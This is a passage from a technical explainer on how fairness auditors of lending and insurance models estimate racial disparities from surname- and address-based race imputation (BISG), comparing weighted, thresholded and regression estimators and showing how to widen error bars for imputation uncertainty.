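# Error bars for group disparities in AI audits when race or sex is imputed from proxies

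## Why auditors impute race and sex, and what an error bar should cover

A fairness audit checks whether an automated system produces different results for different groups. Auditors usually report a difference between two averages, for instance that a lender's model approves Black applicants 10 percentage points less often than White applicants. They add an error bar to show how far chance could have moved that figure. Both calculations require the auditor to know each applicant's race, which very often nobody has recorded.

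An auditor checking a lender's AI model for approving or rejecting car loans might have every applicant's name, address and decision, but not their race. She can still use the name and address to estimate the probability that each applicant is Black, because some surnames are far more common among Black Americans than among White Americans, and many neighbourhoods are mostly Black or mostly White. Statisticians call this imputation. She then uses the probabilities to compare approvals by race. Race is the protected attribute here (the group membership that the audit compares), and name and address are its proxies.

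Her estimate can now be wrong for two reasons. The file covers only some of the people the model will evaluate, so another batch of applicants would give a slightly different answer. The probabilities are also estimates, made from other data, and have errors of their own. An ordinary error bar accounts for the first source of error but treats the probabilities as exact.

### Why the labels are missing

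In American lending, auditors impute race and sex mainly because the law restricts asking for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in credit. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The large exception is home loans, for which lenders must collect this information so that regulators can monitor them. Some small-business lenders must collect it too, and any creditor may ask as part of a formal self-test if it tells applicants that they need not answer. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) points out that credit card and car loan companies are in an awkward position, because they must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not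 ask applicants their race.

Regulators chose this policy knowingly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2003) recommended keeping the ban for non-mortgage credit, reasoning that creditors who know less about applicants' personal characteristics will discriminate less. Many consumer and community groups disagreed, arguing that records of race would make it easier to check compliance, and many of them wanted collection to be mandatory.

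In other cases, demographic data is incomplete for more ordinary reasons. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, lists institutions that never collected the data, people who decline to give it and records that contradict one another. Tomar adds that in some settings one group's labels are missing more often than another's. Privacy is another reason to use proxies. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, cite Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which looked for gaps in how often hosts accept guests, using proxies and privacy-preserving methods instead of collecting protected attributes directly from users.

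### Turning a name and an address into a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Health researchers developed it to study racial disparities in care, and the CFPB later adopted it for fair-lending work. It starts from a census table that gives, for each surname, the share of its bearers in each racial group. It then adjusts those shares for where the person lives. As Xin and colleagues write it, the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r is

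P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [sum over all groups r' of P(r' | s) × P(g | r')]

The vertical bar means "given". P(r | s) comes from the surname table. P(g | r) is the share of group r's members nationwide who live in area g. This differs from the share of the area's residents who belong to the group, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the applicant's area holds 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00006), or 0.67. Equivalently, the surname gives odds of 2 to 3 that the applicant is Black, and the address triples them to 2 to 1.

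White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one, so this area has more White than Black residents. Living there still raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.67, because Black people make up a larger share of the area than of the country, and the surname table already accounts for the sizes of the two groups.

A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name by multiplying each product by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the odds that the applicant is Black rather than White double from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.80. For sex, the usual proxy is the first name alone, and the imputed probability that a person is a woman is the share of people with that name who are women.

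Multiplying the pieces in this way is correct only if surname, first name and address are independent of one another among people of the same race. For example, once the auditor knows that someone is Black, the surname must give no further information about where that person lives. Xin and colleagues call this assumption quite strong and often implausible, and give the example of relatives who share a surname and live near each other. For such a family, the formula counts name and address as separate evidence even though they partly overlap.

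Even if the assumption holds and the probability of 0.67 is correct, a third of the applicants assigned it are White, and the auditor cannot use the formula to tell which ones.

### What regulators expect in late 2026

Federal pressure on lenders to run such audits fell sharply in 2026. Until then, Regulation B contained an "effects test", which prohibited neutral-looking lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Liability of this kind, called disparate impact, requires no proof of intent to discriminate. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21. By then the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to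 the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in a suit filed on October 29 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB's changes leave the general ban on asking about race in place, so a lender that still wants to know whether its model treats groups differently will find it about as hard to check as before, and it has less legal reason to do so.

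State insurance regulators have gone further towards testing, though more slowly than they planned. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) sets out. Two years later the state's Division of Insurance drafted a test for life insurers, which Xin and colleagues describe step by step. An insurer would impute each applicant's race with BIFSG. It would then run a regression, a statistical comparison that holds other factors fixed, of approvals and premiums on imputed race. The fixed factors were policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If the gap passed a set size and its p-value fell below 0.05, the insurer would have to look for the data responsible. (A p-value is the probability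 of a gap at least this large arising by chance when there is no real one.)

In a standard regression, a p-value below 0.05 means that the 95% interval excludes zero, so an interval that was too narrow would have triggered investigations too often in Colorado.

Life insurers proposed an alternative to the draft in June 2024 that gave them more freedom over methods and control variables. The law firm Debevoise objected in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that BIFSG adds a significant error rate to the analysis. Colorado has still not adopted a testing rule. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but told them to expect the requirement in later years. The division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's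 *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the division adopts a rule. However, all three kinds of insurer must comply fully with the state's governance requirements by July 1, 2026, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

Colorado also narrowed its general AI law. The replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

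New York took a looser approach. In a July 2024 circular letter, its Department of Financial Services encouraged insurers to measure whether their underwriting and pricing disproportionately disadvantage protected groups, but it prescribed no method and does not expect insurers to collect race for the purpose. Insurers may infer group membership with "accepted statistical methodologies", which Xin and colleagues interpret as allowing BIFSG. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that state's proposal on December 4. The national association of state insurance commissioners is also expanding a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

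### Audits that relied on imputed race

The cases below come from lending, insurance and taxation. In some, people as well as software influenced the decisions, but the statistical problem is the same.

The best-known example is the CFPB's action over car loans. BISG estimates supported a $98 million case against a major lender (Chen and colleagues), and related cases against other lenders followed between 2014 and 2016. Critics doubted that imputed race was strong enough evidence for such cases. Researchers then tested the method on mortgages, where lenders do record race, and found that it tended to overstate disparities. One of them, Yan Zhang, published a study of fair-lending proxies in 2018. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) lists that study among several that treat the imputation model as known with certainty, so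 Zhang's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the imputed probabilities.

Xin and colleagues compared imputed with self-reported race in an analysis of car insurance premiums in North Carolina. They matched about 1.85 million registered voters, who had stated their own race, to average premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Regressions on BIFSG-imputed race gave gaps that were sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than those from regressions on reported race. They studied this distortion but did not measure imputation uncertainty.

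In a 2023 working paper, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated how US tax audit rates differ by race. Lu and colleagues report that the paper accounted for uncertainty in the imputation model by using their dual bootstrap, which lets that model vary along with the audit data. They knew of little other work on this uncertainty, and many of the studies they surveyed ignored it.

### Two samples and one disparity

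The car-loan auditor never has race, proxies and decisions in the same file, so she has to combine two datasets. The imputation sample contains proxies and true group labels for n_T people. The audit sample contains proxies and the system's outputs for n_P people. Write Z for the proxies, A for the protected attribute (1 for Black, 0 for White) and Y for the output (1 for an approval, 0 for a rejection). She fits an imputation model, pi(Z), to the imputation sample to estimate the probability that A = 1 for someone with proxies Z. She then applies the model to everyone in the audit sample. With BISG, the Census Bureau has in effect done the fitting, and she sees only its published tables.

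What she wants to know is the disparity in the audited population:

disparity = E[Y given A=1] − E[Y given A=0]

E is the average over the whole population. If the model approves 60% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants, the disparity is −10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues allow the two samples to come from different populations, but then the link between proxies and race normally has to be the same in both. A table of that link that holds for the country may not hold for car loan applicants.

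An auditor can calculate this disparity without knowing whether any decision was correct, because it compares only outputs. Researchers call equality on this measure demographic parity. Other audits compare error rates. Tomar defines one such measure, equalized odds, as the larger of two gaps between groups. For a lender, these are the gap in approval rates among people who would repay and the gap among people who would not. To calculate it, the auditor needs each person's true outcome as well as their group, but the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

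### What an error bar measures

Suppose for a moment that the auditor does know everyone's race. Her file holds 1,000 Black applicants, of whom the model approved 600, and 1,000 White applicants, of whom it approved 700. She estimates a disparity of −10 points. Next month's file might give −8 or −13 although nobody has touched the model. The variance measures this scatter from one sample to the next, and its square root is the standard error. For two approval rates the standard error is

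√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives −14.2 to −5.8.

If an auditor repeatedly drew new files and built a 95% interval from each, about 95 of every 100 intervals should contain the true disparity. Coverage is the share that actually contain it. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage misses the true disparity one time in five, rather than the one time in twenty that its reader expects.

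Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the estimates over all those repetitions. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias but no variance, and weighing yourself ten times will not reveal the error. More data reduces variance, but it does not reduce bias that comes from how the auditor measures.

Many estimates have no standard-error formula as simple as the one above, and for these statisticians often use the bootstrap. In reality the auditor cannot draw thousands of new files from the population, so she draws them from the file she has:

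1. From a file of 2,000 applicants, pick 2,000 at random, putting each one back before the next pick. Some applicants turn up twice or three times, and roughly a third do not turn up at all.
2. Calculate the disparity in this new file.
3. Repeat, say, 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

The method works because a large enough sample resembles its population, so the scatter among resampled files imitates the scatter among real ones.

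When race labels are missing, auditors usually calculate each applicant's probability, pi(Z), once and then resample the audit file, which assumes that pi(Z) is exactly right. The resulting interval reflects sampling uncertainty, which comes from having a limited audit file, but leaves out imputation uncertainty, which comes from estimating the probabilities. In a simulation with 1,000 records in each sample, Lu and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals of this sort contained the true disparity only 80% of the time.

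Resampling both files can correct an interval's width but still leave it centred on the wrong value. Suppose the true disparity is −10 points, but proxy errors mix the two groups together, so the estimates average −6. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the 95% interval contains the truth about 53% of the time. If the auditor collects four times as much data, the standard error halves, the interval narrows around −6, and coverage drops below 4%. Lu and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside. They assume that the imputation model is correct and that the estimates converge on the true disparity as the samples grow, and they address only the width. An auditor who publishes an interval around an imputed disparity has to ask both whether it is wide enough and whether it is centred on the true value.

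## From group probabilities to a disparity estimate

An interval can be centred on the wrong value even when every probability in the file is correct. The error arises when the auditor combines the probabilities with the approvals to estimate the disparity. Auditors do this in three main ways, which can give very different estimates on the same file.

Suppose that pi(Z) is exactly right and the file is so large that sampling error is negligible. Any remaining error comes from the proxies themselves and is called proxy bias.

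### Three estimators

The weighted estimator counts each applicant partly towards each group. Someone with a probability of 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. The auditor averages the outputs with these weights:

weighted disparity = [sum of pi × Y] / [sum of pi] − [sum of (1 − pi) × Y] / [sum of (1 − pi)]

For the thresholded estimator, she chooses a cut-off q of at least 0.5. She labels an applicant Black if pi is above q and White if 1 − pi is above q, and drops everyone else. She then compares averages as if the labels were true:

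thresholded disparity = [average Y where pi > q] − [average Y where 1 − pi > q]

Some auditors put each person in the most likely group instead of applying a cut-off. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes this variant. With only two groups, it is equivalent to setting q at 0.5.

For the regression estimator, she fits a straight line to the outputs plotted against pi and takes its slope:

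regression disparity = [sum of (pi − average pi) × (Y − average Y)] / [sum of (pi − average pi)²]

The slope is the change in the predicted approval rate as pi goes from 0 (certainly White) to 1 (certainly Black). An auditor can also regress approvals on the thresholded labels, but without control variables this just gives the thresholded estimate again.

### Two neighbourhoods

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applicants from two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside. Eastside's applicants are 80% Black and Westside's are 20% Black, and address is the only proxy for race.

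| | Black applicants | Approved | White applicants | Approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 520 of 1,000 |
| Westside | 200 | 140 (70%) | 800 | 640 (80%) | 780 of 1,000 |

The model approves 540 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 760 of the 1,000 White applicants, so the true disparity is −22 percentage points. The auditor cannot see approvals by race. She knows only that the model approves 52% of Eastside and 78% of Westside, and that pi is 0.8 in Eastside and 0.2 in Westside. From this she calculates:

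- **Weighted:** the Black average is (0.8 × 520 + 0.2 × 780) / 1,000 = 57.2%, and the White average is (0.2 × 520 + 0.8 × 780) / 1,000 = 72.8%. The disparity is −15.6 points.
- **Thresholded, with q at 0.5:** everyone in Eastside counts as Black and everyone in Westside as White. The disparity is 52 − 78 = −26 points.
- **Regression:** the line runs through two points, so its slope is (0.52 − 0.78) / (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.433. The disparity is −43.3 points.

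None of the three is right, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

### The weighted estimator and gaps between neighbours

The size of each error depends on a covariance between two quantities, which is positive if people with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other, and negative if they tend to have a low value of the other. For group membership A and output Y, the covariance is Cov(A, Y) = E[A × Y] − E[A] × E[Y].

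Write p for the share of applicants who are Black. When the probabilities are correct, p is also the average of pi. In a very large file the weighted disparity settles at

E[pi × Y] / p − E[(1 − pi) × Y] / (1 − p) = Cov(pi, Y) / (p(1 − p))

Putting A in place of pi gives the true disparity, Cov(A, Y) / (p(1 − p)). Subtracting the true disparity from the weighted one leaves −E[(A − pi) × Y] / (p(1 − p)). Among people with the same proxies, pi is simply the average of A, so the average of (A − pi) × Y among them is the covariance of A and Y. Therefore

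weighted − true = −E[Cov(A, Y given Z)] / (p(1 − p))

Chen and colleagues proved this result in 2019. Its covariance term measures how outputs differ between Black and White people who share the same proxies, which here means neighbours, averaged over all neighbourhoods. If the model approves Black applicants less often than their White neighbours, the covariance is negative and the weighted estimator understates the gap.

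The estimate understates the disparity because the auditor cannot tell who is Black within a neighbourhood. In Eastside, she assigns both groups the same 52% approval rate and misses the 10-point gap between them. For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance within a neighbourhood is the Black share times the White share times the difference in approval rates. This is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.016 in Eastside, and the same in Westside. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25, the error is 0.016 / 0.25 = 0.064. Adding it to the true disparity of −0.22 gives the estimate of −0.156, as before.

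If the model treated neighbours of different races alike, the weighted estimator would be exactly right. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is 70% one race and 30% the other, and the poor neighbourhood is the reverse. The true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 points. The weighted estimator also gives 40, while the thresholded estimator gives 100.

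Software that calculates its output from a fixed set of inputs gives the same output to people with identical inputs. So if the proxies in an audit of an AI system include every input the system uses, the covariance is zero and the weighted estimator is correct. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. Chen and colleagues confirmed it with mortgage data in which they imputed race from income and simulated approvals that depended only on income.

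A real lending model also uses credit history, debts and other inputs, which a surname and an address only partly capture. To meet the condition, the auditor would need an imputation sample that records race and all those inputs. Lu and colleagues use the weighted estimator for their dual bootstrap and assume that the average covariance is zero.

McCartan and colleagues report that standard estimates from BISG probabilities often understate disparities, and the shortfall can be large. Among North Carolina voters, who state their own race, the Black–White gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG-based estimator gave 24.1. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loan applications in which the weighted estimator gave an approval gap of 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with race probabilities based on images of the applicants. The image-based figure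 is also an estimate, so it is a weaker benchmark than the gap calculated from voters' stated race.

### The regression estimator and gaps within a race

As the file grows, the regression slope converges to Cov(pi, Y) / Var(pi), where Var(pi) is the variance of the probabilities. We can compare this slope with the true disparity by splitting the covariance in the numerator into within-race and between-race parts.

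The part between the races is p(1 − p) times the gap in average output times the gap in average pi. The gap in average output is the true disparity. The gap in average pi is Var(pi) / (p(1 − p)). In the example, Black applicants have an average pi of 0.68 and White applicants 0.32, a gap of 0.36, which matches 0.09 / 0.25. Multiplying the pieces together gives the true disparity times Var(pi). Dividing everything by Var(pi) then leaves

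regression − true = E[Cov(pi, Y given A)] / Var(pi)

This covariance compares people of the same race. It is negative if Black applicants with more typically Black names or addresses are approved less often than other Black applicants, and the same is true among White applicants. In the example it is clearly negative, because Black applicants have a 50% approval rate in Eastside and 70% in Westside. The regression attributes that difference between neighbourhoods to race.

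For the check, 80% of Black applicants live in Eastside and 20% in Westside. The two values of pi differ by 0.6, and the approval rates differ by −0.20. The covariance among Black applicants is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.0192, and it is the same among White applicants. Dividing by 0.09 gives an error of −0.213. Adding this error to −0.22 gives −0.433.

The regression estimator is right if the proxies have no link to the output once race is known. Fisher and colleagues prove this and describe Pace's simulation of a lender. When the lender based its fee directly on race, the estimator appeared unbiased. When the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's neighbourhood, the condition failed and the estimator was far off. Other proxies can cause the same problem. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) includes an audit of who has a high income that imputes race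 partly from occupation, which is linked to income even among people of the same race.

The estimated gap can even exceed 100 points, which is impossible. In Chen and colleagues' example of the rich and poor neighbourhoods, approval rates differ by 100 points while the racial probabilities differ by only 0.4, so the slope gives an estimated gap of 100/0.4 = 250 points.

To make the regression's condition easier to meet, Fisher and colleagues drop the address and impute race from surnames alone, though this makes the estimate noisier. In a partly simulated study of Los Angeles mortgages from 2023, their approach cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates to 2.2 percentage points, from 10.6 with the weighted estimator. They also adjusted the race probabilities for income, so the change of estimator may not explain all of the improvement.

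McCartan and colleagues still use addresses, but they compare people with different surnames within the same area. They assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. For the North Carolina voters, their preferred model estimated a gap of 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6. The assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name, and is doubtful for broad categories such as "Asian", in which surnames reveal national origin.

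### When the truth lies between the two

The weighted and regression estimates both have Cov(pi, Y) on top, so one is a fixed multiple of the other:

weighted = regression × Var(pi) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so the weighted estimate is 0.36 × (−43.3) = −15.6. The multiplier is 1 when the proxies reveal everyone's race and falls towards 0 as they become less informative. The two estimates therefore always have the same sign, and with imperfect proxies the weighted one is nearer zero (unless both are zero).

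The formulas also have opposite signs in front of their covariances, so the two estimates bracket the true disparity when both covariances have the same sign, as −43.3 and −15.6 bracket −22. If both are negative, the weighted estimate is above the truth and the regression estimate is below it, and if both are positive, the reverse holds. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced this bracket.

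In lending, both covariances are plausibly negative. The model may approve Black applicants less often than their White neighbours, and may approve people of either race less often in mostly Black areas, which tend to be poorer. But if only one of these is true, the bracket fails.

Suppose the model approves Black applicants more often than their White neighbours, at 54% against 44% in Eastside and 86% against 76% in Westside. The overall approval rates are still 52% and 78%, so the auditor has the same information and calculates the same three estimates as before. But the true disparity is now −9.2 points, and all three estimates overstate it. The covariance between neighbours is now positive, while the covariance within each race is still negative.

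The true disparity can also be larger than the regression estimate. This happens if the model favours White applicants over their Black neighbours but, within each race, approves people in mostly Black areas more often.

The auditor cannot determine the signs of the two covariances from the audit file, because both involve true race. She needs either a convincing argument from outside the data or some people whose race she knows. When the proxies are names and addresses, few people share identical values, so gaps among those who do are hard to measure. She can instead group people with similar values of pi, because the average covariance given pi equals the average covariance given Z.

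Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*. They trained models to predict who voted in 2016 in six southern states whose voters report their race. They took 150,000 people from each state and used the true race of only 1,500 of them to check the signs. Once they allowed for sampling error, the bracket contained the true gap in every state. It was on average 3.8 times narrower than worst-case bounds.

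They checked gaps in error rates as well as in average predictions. For error rates, an auditor applies the same formulas only to the people concerned, such as those who did vote. The probabilities then have to be correct for that subgroup, which can be hard to ensure when they come from census tables for the whole population.

### How the threshold moves the estimate

The thresholded estimator is harder to predict, because both gaps between neighbours and differences between areas affect it. As the sample grows, its average for Black applicants settles at the average for people labelled Black, a result that *ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race from names, also derives. Some of those people are White, and some Black applicants are missing from the group. Chen and colleagues' formula for the resulting error has three terms, which simplify to two:

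error in the Black average = w × (White rate − Black rate, among people labelled Black) − m × (Black rate outside the labelled group − Black rate inside it)

Here w is the share of people labelled Black who are really White, and m is the share of Black people whom the auditor labels White or drops. In the example both are 0.2. In Eastside, the approval rate is 10 points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants. Black applicants' approval rate is 20 points higher in Westside than in Eastside. The error is therefore 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.02, which lowers the estimated Black approval rate to 52% from the true 54%. By the same calculation, the estimated White rate rises to 78% from the true 76%, so the estimated disparity is −26 points instead of −22.

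Thresholding replaces 200 Black applicants from Westside, 140 of whom the model approved, with 200 White applicants from Eastside, 120 of whom it approved.

Chen and colleagues list conditions under which the thresholded estimator must overstate a gap that disadvantages Black applicants:

- Among people with the same label, the model approves Black applicants at least as often as White ones.
- The model approves correctly labelled Black applicants no more often than other Black applicants, and correctly labelled White applicants no less often than other White applicants.

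At least one of these comparisons must also show a difference. If the differences are all in the opposite direction, the estimator understates the gap. If they are in conflicting directions, as in the two-neighbourhood example, whether the estimator overstates or understates the gap depends on their sizes.

Xin and colleagues show that regressions on assigned race yield mixtures of the true group effects. If labelling errors are random, this mixing shrinks the estimated disparity. Had the mislabelled applicants in the example been typical of their races, the average approval rates would have been 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 76 = 58.4% for those labelled Black and 71.6% for those labelled White, a disparity of only −13.2 points. But the White applicants labelled Black all live in Eastside, where approval rates are low, so the estimated disparity is larger than the true one.

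Raising the threshold changes the balance. A stricter cut-off usually means fewer White people among those labelled Black, so w falls. It also leaves out more Black people, so m rises, and the difference between areas counts for more. (In the two-neighbourhood example, any cut-off from 0.5 to just below 0.8 gives −26 points, and a higher one leaves nobody to compare.)

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They imputed race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for census statistics, and compared cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, more so at higher cut-offs. The share of applicants it left out rose from 6.5% to 63% as the cut-off rose from 0.5 to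 0.9. The weighted estimator understated both gaps.

The cause was mainly where people lived. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts above the cut-off had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. This probably explains much of the overstatement in earlier tests of BISG on mortgages, since BISG also relies on addresses. The weighted estimator understated the disparity because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimator could err in either direction and the weighted one was nearly right.

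A cut-off of 0.5 gave the estimate closest to the true disparity, but Chen and colleagues do not recommend it for that reason. The estimate was close because two errors of opposite sign partly cancelled out, which may not happen in another dataset. An auditor without true labels cannot find the best cut-off.

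## How error in the imputation model adds to the variance

Whichever estimator the auditor chooses, her error bar also has to account for error in the imputed probabilities. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1980s for problems unrelated to race.

### Generated regressors

A generated regressor is a variable in a statistical model that was estimated in an earlier step rather than observed. Such variables are common in macroeconomics. For example, some theories hold that only unexpected changes in the money supply affect output. Nobody records what people expected, so economists can forecast money growth from past data, use the forecast errors to measure the surprises and regress output on them. Oxley and McAleer (1993), in *Econometric Issues in Macroeconomic Models with Generated Regressors*, review models with such "surprise" terms. The classic paper on the general problem is Pagan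 (1984), *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*.

Standard software treats the estimated column as observed data, so its standard error ignores the uncertainty from estimating that column. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, warned that the resulting hypothesis tests are biased even in large samples. They gave a general method to correct the standard errors, and the correction made a major difference to the tests in two examples from published research.

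In the regression estimator, pi(Z) is a generated regressor in the literal sense. In the weighted estimator it is a weight, but the same reasoning applies. (Prediction errors can also bias the later estimate, as Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, but that is a separate problem from variance.)

### One set of equations for both stages

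The standard way to get the right variance is to treat the two stages as one calculation. *A method of moments interpretation of sequential estimators* (Newey, 1984) treats such procedures as a single method-of-moments problem, in which the estimates are the values that make a set of averages equal zero.

Lu and colleagues do this for the weighted estimator, with logistic regression as the imputation model:

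pi(Z) = exp(a·Z) / (1 + exp(a·Z))

Here a is a list of coefficients, one for each proxy plus a constant, and a·Z multiplies each proxy by its coefficient and adds up the results. Write M1 for the weighted average output of Black applicants and M0 for that of White applicants. The estimates solve three equations together:

- average of Z × (A − pi(Z)) over the imputation sample = 0
- average of pi(Z) × (Y − M1) over the audit sample = 0
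- average of (1 − pi(Z)) × (Y − M0) over the audit sample = 0

The equation for the imputation sample is the usual one for fitting a logistic regression, and the other two define the weighted averages. Solving all three together gives exactly the same disparity, M1 − M0, as working in two steps, but it lets the auditor trace how M1 and M0 change with an error in a.

### The two parts of the variance

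Write D(a) for the weighted disparity that she would calculate from the audit file if she knew the true coefficients a, and D(â) for the one she gets with her estimates â. If â is close to a, then

D(â) − disparity ≈ [D(a) − disparity] + G × (â − a)

G is the slope of the disparity with respect to the coefficients. The part in square brackets depends only on who happens to be in the audit sample, and G × (â − a) only on who happens to be in the imputation sample. If she drew the two samples independently, their variances add:

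variance of the estimated disparity = V / n_P + G S G' / n_T

V / n_P is the sampling term, the only part that an ordinary error bar measures. V itself is the variance, from one applicant to the next, of

pi × (Y − M1) / p − (1 − pi) × (Y − M0) / (1 − p)

where p is again the share of applicants who are Black.

G S G' / n_T is the imputation term. S / n_T is the variance of the estimated coefficients, so S is large when each labelled record reveals little about the link between proxies and race. G converts errors in the coefficients into errors in the disparity:

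G = E[pi × (1 − pi) × Z × ((Y − M1) / p + (Y − M0) / (1 − p))]

G is a row with one entry per coefficient, and G' is the same list written as a column, so G S G' is a single number. With only one coefficient, it is G² × S.

The two-neighbourhood example shows how much variance error in the imputation model can add. To keep proxy bias out of the calculation, suppose the lender's model now approves both races at the same rate within each neighbourhood, 52% in Eastside and 78% in Westside. The true disparity is then −15.6 points, and the weighted estimator is correct. The audit sample has 2,000 applicants, half from each neighbourhood. The imputation sample has only 200 people, 100 from each.

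With two neighbourhoods, the logistic model reproduces the observed share of Black people in each. Each share has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A rise of one percentage point in Eastside's estimated share makes the estimated disparity 0.26 points more negative, and the same rise in Westside's makes it 0.26 points less negative, because the neighbourhoods' approval rates differ by 0.26. The imputation part of the standard error is therefore 0.26 × √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.0147, or 1.47 points.

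The gap between the approval rates has a standard error of 2.05 points. The weighted estimator multiplies this by the gap in pi, which is 0.6, so sampling contributes 1.23 points. Combining this with the 1.47 points from error in the imputation model gives a total standard error of √(1.23² + 1.47²) = 1.92 points. A correct 95% interval therefore extends 3.8 points to either side of the estimate. An ordinary interval, which ignores the imputation model's error, extends only 2.4 points and contains the true disparity about 79% of the time.

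For a larger model, the auditor can calculate the variance numerically from the stacked equations instead of deriving G by hand. Lu and colleagues point to an R package, geex, that does this. In their simulations, this approach gave nearly the same interval widths as resampling both datasets, and they note that it often needs much less computing.

### What makes the imputation term large

A larger audit sample shrinks V / n_P but does not change G S G' / n_T. If the auditor in the example obtains 200,000 applications, her ordinary standard error falls to 0.12 points, while the correct one is still 1.48. An interval based on the ordinary standard error then contains the true disparity only 13% of the time. The correct standard error cannot fall below 1.47 points, however many applications she adds, unless she also improves the imputation model.

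What matters is the ratio of the two sample sizes:

correct standard error / ordinary standard error = √(1 + (G S G' / V) × (n_P / n_T))

Doubling both samples leaves this ratio unchanged, so the tests that Murphy and Topel criticised stay wrong in large samples. The ratio also shows when an auditor can safely ignore the imputation term. In the example, G S G' / V is 0.14, so an imputation sample about 1.4 times the size of the audit sample keeps the ordinary standard error within 5% of the correct one. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo (2023), in *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors*, state the general rule that first-stage error becomes negligible when the first-stage sample is much larger than the second-stage sample.

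A large imputation sample can still contain few members of a small group. The formula for G divides by p, the group's share. For a rare group, imputation adds variance to the group's average output roughly in proportion to 1 / (n_T × p). The effective sample size is therefore the number of group members in the imputation sample, which is about 20 if the group makes up 1% of 2,000 labelled records.

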